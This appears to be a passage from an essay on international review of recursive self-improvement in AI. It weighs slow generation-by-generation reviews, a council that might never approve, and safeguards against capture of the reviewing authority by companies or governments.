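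Under the procedure, work on each generation could begin only after reviewers had finished with the last one. If a review took six months, an illegal project that produced a new generation every two weeks could complete 13 in that time. Slow reviews are therefore safe only while verification is good enough to keep such projects rare and small. The authority could review small changes to an approved system more quickly, but it would have to define "small" by how much a change affects what the system can do, since a minor change in code can make the system much more capable.

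A council might also never say yes. One member of Conitzer's working group declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list of conditions for starting RSI. If most representatives felt the same way, the procedure would amount to a permanent ban, and developers would waste years gathering evidence that could not change the result. When the council refuses, it should name the claims that failed and the evidence that would support them, and the refusal should expire so the developer can apply again. If the council cannot name any such evidence, it should openly debate and vote on a ban. A ban might be right, but people who could lose the chance of a cure deserve to know that their representatives chose it.

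Finally, a company or government could capture the authority. To reduce this risk, the authority should not own or build AI systems, a separate body should appoint the reviewers, and members should vote in public. A fifth of the member states should be able to suspend any permission while reviewers reconsider it, which would make it harder for a captured majority to protect a dangerous launch.

But rules that make it easy to stop a launch also help anyone who wants to stop a competitor. A court could limit this abuse by checking whether the authority applied the same ceiling and the same standard of evidence to every applicant. The court would not need to understand the AI system, but it would need the reviewers' full findings, including the parts withheld from the public. If the United States and China jointly captured the authority, no court could do much about it. Other countries could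 publicly withdraw their consent but could not stop the launch.
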